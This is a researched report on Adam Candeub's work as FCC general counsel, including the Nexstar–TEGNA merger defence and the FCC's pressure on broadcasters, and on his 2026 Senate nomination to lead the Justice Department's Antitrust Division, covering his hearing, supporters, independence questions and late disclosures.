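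His record on artificial intelligence is thin and consists mainly of the titles of articles and appearances. He wrote a *Forbes* column in 2019 asking whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would benefit China, gave the Daily Caller an interview in 2025 on the risks and benefits of regulating AI, and spoke at its "America First AI" event that October. Trump told the FCC's chairman in December 2025 to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state laws, but Candeub's Senate disclosures list no work on that question.

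### Nexstar and TEGNA

The most contested merger of Candeub's tenure was in local television. In August 2025 Nexstar, the largest owner of American television stations, agreed to buy its rival TEGNA for $6.2 billion. FCC rules bar a company's stations from reaching more than 39 per cent of the country's television households, and also limit how many stations a company may own in one area. Nexstar and TEGNA together would exceed the national cap, so they needed a waiver.

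The FCC's Media Bureau approved the deal on 19 March 2026, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division cleared it the same month. The commissioners never voted on it. Law360's *FCC Staff Are Making Big Decisions, But The Tactic Isn't New* pointed out that earlier chairmen had also left major decisions to staff. That is a fair defence of the practice in general, but it is less persuasive here because the staff waived one of the best-known limits on media ownership, and a vote would have made the commissioners accountable for the waiver.

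The opponents were an unusual coalition that included the conservative news channel Newsmax, the liberal advocacy group Free Press, state broadband associations, labour groups, and the satellite company DIRECTV, which pays stations for the right to carry them. The day after the approval, they began challenging it in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that it broke both the national cap and the local limits.

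Candeub supervised the defence. In April his office persuaded the court not to suspend the approval while the case continued. It then asked the judges to dismiss the appeals without considering the cap. It argued that no court may hear the case until the full Commission answers the opponents' request to review the bureau's decision.

This is an orthodox reading of the Communications Act, which requires parties to request review by the commissioners before going to court. But a bureau's approval can take effect at once, while the commissioners can take months or longer to answer the request. If courts always wait for them, two companies could combine their newsrooms and sell off stations before any judge considers whether the waiver was legal.

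DIRECTV and eight state attorneys general had brought separate antitrust suits in another court, and in April a federal judge there blocked the merger until those suits end, Larkin reported. The FCC's approval did not prevent this, because the FCC decides whether a merger serves the public interest under the Communications Act, while an antitrust court decides whether it may substantially lessen competition. For the same reason, the judge's order does not show that the Media Bureau misapplied the ownership rules. Larkin still described the merger as blocked in July 2026, and the D.C. Circuit case was pending when Candeub described it to the Senate.

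It is not public whether Candeub told the Media Bureau that it could waive the cap, though it would have been normal for the bureau to ask his office.

### Criticism of the merger record

The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, wrote in *Economic Liberties’ Statement on Adam Candeub’s Nomination Hearing* (2026) that the FCC had "rubber-stamped every major broadcast, cable, and wireless consolidation" while Candeub was general counsel.

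The FCC approved several large deals, including Verizon's purchase of Frontier, T-Mobile's purchase of most of UScellular and the merger of Skydance with Paramount, the owner of CBS. In return it often got promises that had little to do with competition. Verizon and T-Mobile gave up their diversity programmes before their approvals. Skydance promised to have no such programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. A critic could reasonably find this worse than rubber-stamping the deals, since the agency was using its power over mergers to obtain things it might not have been able to order directly.

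When Trump nominated Candeub in July 2026, Carr defended his work in general terms, saying he had "always brought a thoughtful and sensible approach" that drew on his academic experience. That praise does not address the complaint about mergers, which is about decisions that Carr, his fellow commissioners and their staff made. Candeub's documented role was to defend one of those decisions in court.

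### Pressure on broadcasters

The group also accused Candeub of being "a central architect" of Carr's use of the agency to punish media outlets critical of the Trump administration.

Candeub had little or no part in the start of the campaign. On 22 January 2025 Carr revived complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations that his predecessor had dismissed days before. The CBS complaint alleged "news distortion" in the editing of a *60 Minutes* interview with Kamala Harris. The FCC has long had a policy against deliberately falsifying the news, but it has rarely enforced it, partly because Congress has forbidden the agency to censor broadcasts. Paramount paid $16 million in July 2025 to settle Trump's own lawsuit over the interview, and the FCC approved its merger with Skydance later that month.

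In September 2025, after the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks on ABC about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way" and talked about the duties of licensed stations. Within hours, Nexstar, which needed the FCC's approval to buy TEGNA, announced that its ABC stations would drop Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended it for several days. Nexstar said the FCC had not influenced its decision. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, compared Carr's words to a mobster's threat. Carr denied threatening ABC's licences and has argued that broadcasters owe the public something in return for using public airwaves.

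That argument resembles the "regulatory bargain" in Candeub's scholarship, but this does not make him its author. The American Economic Liberties Project gave no example of anything he wrote, advised or decided in these disputes, though his office probably advised on some of them. He repeatedly declined to discuss the FCC's controversies with senators, according to FGS Global's *Candeub confirmation hearing sharpens the enforcement agenda, leaves the independence question open*.

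His silence is more awkward than it would be for most agency lawyers, because he had opposed federal pressure on platforms in his brief in *Murthy v. Missouri*. In March 2024 he also wrote about *NRA v. Vullo*, in which a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group. That May, the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce private companies into punishing speech for them. Critics accuse Carr of doing that to ABC and its affiliates.

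## Nomination to lead the Antitrust Division

The assistant attorney general who runs the Antitrust Division decides which mergers the Justice Department challenges, which monopolists it sues and which price-fixers it prosecutes. The Division shares the civil work with the FTC, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. To block a merger, the Division must persuade a judge. Many cases end in settlements, so much of the assistant attorney general's power lies in deciding which terms to accept. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, the company must disclose most of its lobbying over a civil settlement, and a federal judge must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest, though judges rarely reject one.

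### The vacancy

The Senate confirmed Gail Slater, Trump's first choice to lead the Antitrust Division in his second term, by 78 votes to 19 in March 2025. She left in February 2026. The consultancy FGS Global described her departure as a resignation in *President Trump to Nominate Adam Candeub for Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust*, but news organizations reported at the time that the administration had forced her out.

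Her relations with the department's leaders had broken down over lobbying. In July 2025 the department fired two of her deputies after a dispute about a settlement that let Hewlett Packard Enterprise buy a rival, Juniper Networks. One of them, the law professor Roger Alford, then publicly accused senior officials, including Stanley Woodward, of giving in to well-connected lobbyists. The department replied that it had based the settlement on the merits of the case.

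Omeed Assefi, who had run the Division before Slater arrived, returned as acting head. He oversaw what CBS News called a controversial settlement with Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. State attorneys general continued the case without the department and won a jury verdict. Alford (2026), who calls himself a conservative populist, told a hearing in May that he was "deeply concerned" about how the department had handled the matter. Democratic lawmakers led by Warren and Klobuchar wrote to the department's inspector general about meetings between companies' representatives and senior officials, raising possible breaches of antitrust, ethics and bribery laws. These events explain why senators asked Candeub so much about independence, though none of them concerned his own conduct.

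Samia (2026) reported in *DOJ Antitrust Chief Assefi and Dhillon, Department’s Civil Rights Head, Consider Leaving* that by mid-April Assefi was considering a move to private practice. He left in June, and Woodward, by then associate attorney general, took over direct oversight of the Division. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* noted that he did so without formally announcing it or consulting the Senate. The associate attorney general already supervised the Division, so Woodward may not have needed a new appointment. But the arrangement removed a layer of review, because the official who would normally check the antitrust chief's decisions was now making them.

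### Selection

CBS News reported in late May that the administration was considering Candeub, following up a story in The Capitol Forum. On 25 June Reuters confirmed that Trump was expected to choose him. Trump had discussed the job that week with Candeub, acting attorney general Todd Blanche, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and White House counsel David Warrington, according to *Trump to tap telecom regulatory lawyer as DOJ antitrust head* (Godoy, 2026).

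Trump sent the nomination to the Senate on 21 July. The National Association of Broadcasters congratulated Candeub the same day, praising his "thoughtful engagement" on the problems local stations face in competing with large technology firms (MLex, *National Association of Broadcasters congratulates Candeub on US DOJ AAG nomination*, 2026). The association's members include companies that want to buy more stations, and the Division reviews their mergers, so a critic of the FCC's record on consolidation would be unlikely to find the praise reassuring.

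### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard Candeub on 5 August, fifteen days after his nomination. He shared a panel with a judicial nominee and two nominees to the Sentencing Commission (Grassley, 2026, *Grassley Opens Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*).

In his opening statement, Candeub set out plans that went well beyond technology, into housing, healthcare and higher education, according to FGS Global. But he also called antitrust law a "very blunt instrument" and said enforcers must use it with "the greatest care", according to May (2026), *Prospective head of US DOJ Antitrust Division commits to 'cautious' enforcement*. These positions are compatible, since an official can look at more industries and still bring few cases, but they make it hard to predict how he would handle a borderline merger.

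His past work gives some idea of what he might mean in healthcare. In 2020 he wrote a paper for the American Board of Physician Specialties, which certifies doctors, calling for antitrust enforcement against the much larger American Board of Medical Specialties. If hospitals and insurers insist on one body's certificate, that body can keep rivals out and charge doctors more. This is a conventional antitrust argument, though he made it on behalf of a competitor. He has written about campus discipline and free speech in higher education, but his publication list includes nothing on competition between colleges.

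Housing is more awkward, because his questionnaire lists a 2024 paper on algorithmic rental pricing programs, which recommend rents to landlords. Its title says that they make markets more efficient and "Cannot Restrain Trade in Violation of the Antitrust Laws". In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, the best-known supplier, alleging that its software used competing landlords' private data and so helped them raise rents together. RealPage denied this, and the two sides agreed to a settlement in November 2025. A landlord who checks public listings before setting a rent is competing normally. The objection is that when many landlords give confidential figures to one system and follow its advice, the effect could be much the same as if they had met to fix prices.

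In a letter of 29 July, Candeub told the committee that the paper was a "working draft" that he had never completed or published, so it carries less weight as a statement of his settled view. Still, the title makes the very strong claim that these programs "cannot" break the law, and it is the clearest evidence of his thinking on a question that now extends well beyond rents, as more companies let software set their prices.

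At the hearing, Candeub also gave his clearest public account so far of the consumer welfare standard, FGS Global reported, and said that it covers more than price. Courts and enforcers already count a loss of quality, choice or innovation as harm to consumers. For example, if two hospitals merged and kept their prices the same but let waiting times double, the Division could argue in court that patients were worse off. The standard becomes much harder to apply if it also covers a company's influence on public debate, which Candeub had included among antitrust's concerns in his Project 2025 chapter.

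### Google and Apple

*Trump's antitrust pointman could reshape Big Tech cases against Google and Apple* (Mallon, 2026) pointed out that Candeub would inherit the department's cases against both companies. In August 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default. The department asked him to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025 but restricted exclusive contracts, including those for Google's AI app, Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors. Another judge found in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized parts of the market for online advertising. The department sued Apple in March 2024, alleging that its restrictions make it harder for iPhone users to switch to other phones.

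The judges in both Google suits had ruled against the company before Candeub's nomination, so he would mostly influence appeals, settlements and the enforcement of court orders. The Apple case had not gone to trial, so he would have more say over how the department argues it and whether it settles. He has criticized both companies for years. In 2019 he published a column titled "Google's IP Theft Entrenches Its Monopoly Power", and in 2023 he urged lawmakers not to let Apple and Google "off the hook" on protecting children. The companies' lawyers would certainly quote these statements, though strong opinions do not usually disqualify a government lawyer from a case.

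His antitrust experience is mostly academic. He taught a course on regulated industries and antitrust from 2004 to 2009, wrote about when a monopolist must deal with its rivals, and testified to the Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee in March 2023 about dominant digital platforms. None of the ten most significant cases he listed for the Senate concerned antitrust, although one involved the FCC's approval of a merger. Senators examined his lack of enforcement experience at the hearing, according to Legis1.

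### Supporters

A group of former political appointees at the Justice Department and its Antitrust Division endorsed Candeub on 4 August, in *Nomination of Adam Candeub as Assistant Attorney General, Antitrust Division* (2026), and urged the Senate to confirm him promptly. Their support is probably the best answer to the complaint about his experience, since they know what the job involves, although political appointees often endorse their own party's nominees.

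The Little Tech Association, a coalition of more than 200 founders, investors and other people in technology, praised his body of work in its *Nomination of D. Adam Candeub to serve as Assistant Attorney General* (2026). Small technology firms often depend on larger ones for app stores, search traffic and advertising, so they have a direct interest in an enforcer who distrusts those companies. Engine, which also advocates for start-ups, opposed NTIA's Section 230 petition in 2020, but a firm can reasonably want both strict antitrust enforcement and broad Section 230 immunity.

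The conservative commentator Jack Posobiec, who had appeared on a panel with Candeub in 2023, went further in *Big Tech critic Adam Candeub is the right man* (2026), calling him "uniquely qualified" because of a record of "dismantling Big Tech overreach". "Dismantling" is far too strong a word. Candeub has argued against the platforms for longer than most conservatives, but he lost his suits against Twitter, and the FCC never adopted the rules that NTIA requested.

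Other supporters like him for his restraint. *Senate Big Tech Warriors, It's Time to Confirm Adam Candeub*, an opinion article in The Daily Signal, praised him as someone who would pursue the large platforms but would not "shake down everyone else" for publicity. Business groups that want fewer merger challenges and populists who want more could both support him based on his statements, and at least one side would probably be disappointed.

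### Independence from the White House

Law360's *Senate Panel Presses DOJ Antitrust Pick On Independence* reported that several Democrats challenged Candeub's independence. In his opening remarks, Dick Durbin, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Trump of using federal power to protect allies and attack perceived enemies (Office of Senator Dick Durbin, 2026). Cory Booker opposed the nomination. The corporate advisory firm FGS Global concluded that Candeub's testimony had left the question of his independence open.

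Some of the doubt came from his work at the FCC. PYMNTS's *Senator Presses Trump Antitrust Nominee Over FCC’s Role in Content Oversight* (2026) described sharp questions from a Republican, apparently John Kennedy of Louisiana, about the agency's scrutiny of television networks and its authority over what they broadcast. FGS Global reported that Candeub declined to discuss such matters, citing legal privilege. His duty of confidentiality as a lawyer barred him from describing his advice to the FCC's chairman, but privilege would not have stopped him from giving his own view of how the First Amendment limits regulators, a subject he had written about before he joined the agency.

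On 12 July, Candeub also signed a letter urging the Senate to confirm Blanche as attorney general. Blanche, who would be Candeub's superior, had taken part in Trump's discussion of the antitrust job less than three weeks earlier. Former officials often sign such letters, and doing so is not improper, but it does not help a nominee who needs to show that he can resist pressure from the department's leaders. Candeub told the Senate Judiciary Committee about the letter on 4 August, the day it approved Blanche by 12 votes to 10, according to its *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026).

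Woodward defended political involvement in antitrust cases that September. He said it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials, according to Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role*. He has a point, since the antitrust chief is a presidential appointee with superiors, and somebody accountable to voters should set policy. But most critics of the recent settlements, who do not want career staff to run the department either, object to companies getting better terms than the evidence justifies by hiring people with access to senior officials. Candeub would face this problem from a weaker position than Slater did, because he would report to Woodward, who has already been running the Division.

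The American Economic Liberties Project worried that Candeub would "carry water for big corporations", citing mainly the FCC's approval of mergers. He has also been vague about possible conflicts of interest. When the committee asked him to identify any that might arise in the new job, he wrote "Not applicable", adding only that he works closely with ethics lawyers. He gave this answer although he had supervised the defence of the FCC's approval of Nexstar's purchase of TEGNA, a merger the Antitrust Division had also reviewed, and had run a consulting business from 2021 to 2025.

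### The missing disclosures

The committee asks nominees to list almost everything they have published or said in public. Candeub wrote in his original questionnaire that he had "conducted a diligent search" and believed he had provided all the material. He then sent three letters, dated 10 July, 29 July and 4 August, adding what he had missed.

Patrick McNeil, who writes a newsletter on nominations and considers Candeub's conduct disqualifying, put the number of undisclosed items at over 100 in *DOJ nominee failed to disclose 100+ items* (McNeil, 2026). The letters support this figure, adding about 120 items, depending on how one counts. Roughly 45 are interviews and press reports, 40 are talks, and only 16 are articles or papers that Candeub wrote. Much of the rest is trivial, such as old syllabuses and conference panels from the 2000s.

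Candeub called the omissions unintentional and pointed to his long career in government and academia. That explanation is easy to believe for most of the list, since it is hard to remember every panel from 2007. It is weaker for recent items, such as a talk he gave on 18 June 2026, about three weeks before he filed. In his last letter, he thanked the committee for drawing missing items to his attention, which suggests that its staff found many of them. That letter, by far the longest of the three, reached senators the day before they questioned him.

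The most damaging additions were two 2017 articles on VDARE, a website that campaigned against immigration and published white nationalists. One, from March, was titled "Shabbat Meditation: Immigration And Three Twitchy Jewish Nerves". The other, from May, attacked the Fourth Circuit on the day it ruled against Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. McNeil called the articles anti-Muslim and wrote that the failures to disclose became clear during the hearing, but Candeub had already reported both articles to the committee in his letter of 10 July. The questionnaire lists an article from 7 July, so he filed it no earlier than that day and corrected the omission within three days, before Trump formally nominated him.

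This makes deliberate concealment less likely, because he may have expected somebody to find the articles, but it has no bearing on his choice to publish them on VDARE. Candeub listed the two articles in his letter without explaining or disowning them. Publishing on VDARE doesn't prove that he shared its other contributors' views, but its reputation was well known in 2017, and the next year he became co-counsel for Jared Taylor in the suit against Twitter. Writing for a website is a freer choice than representing an unpopular client, which is an ordinary part of legal work, and senators could fairly have wanted him to explain why he wrote for VDARE.

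### The 1994 article and the 2020 election

Durbin also questioned Candeub about "Motive Crimes and Other Minds", an article he published in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 1994, while he was a student. McNeil describes it as offensive and as opposing the Violence Against Women Act. One provision of that act, which Congress passed later in 1994, let victims of violence "motivated by gender" sue their attackers. As the title suggests, the article deals with laws that depend on what was in another person's mind. Establishing that is a real difficulty for such a provision. The Supreme Court struck the provision down in 2000 on the separate ground that Congress had no power to enact it.

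Candeub disclosed this article in his original questionnaire. It is more than thirty years old and is very weak evidence of how he would enforce competition law. The objection is about his judgment and attitudes, and the VDARE articles, which he wrote as a tenured professor, are more relevant to those.

Several Democrats asked him about the outcome of the 2020 election, and he refused to answer, according to McNeil. Although an antitrust chief has no role in elections, the question tested whether he would contradict the president on a matter of fact, and an independent enforcer may have to tell the White House things it does not want to hear. The question also had a more specific purpose, because he had called the election "crooked" in a private email, and his refusal left senators without a public explanation of that remark.

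### Where the nomination stands

The Senate confirmed Blanche by 50 votes to 49 early on 8 August, then recessed for the summer until 14 September, according to Critical Report's *Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche Receives Senate Confirmation* (2026). Candeub did not get a vote before the recess. By 19 November, the Senate Judiciary Committee had posted his written answers to senators' follow-up questions, a normal step before a vote, on its *Nominations* page (2026).

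As of 5 December 2026, there is no clear sign that either the committee or the full Senate has voted on Candeub's nomination. The news on 1 December that Jeremy Broggi was succeeding him at the FCC suggests he is leaving that job, but does not establish that the Senate has confirmed him. Since autumn 2025, the Senate has been able to confirm dozens of lower-ranking nominees in a single vote, so his confirmation could attract little attention.

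If the committee still has to vote, the Republicans' 12 to 10 majority should be enough to approve the nomination. If one Republican joined all the Democrats, however, the vote would be tied, and the nomination would not go to the floor with the committee's approval. If the Senate has not acted by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the nomination will lapse, and Trump will have to resubmit it or choose someone else.
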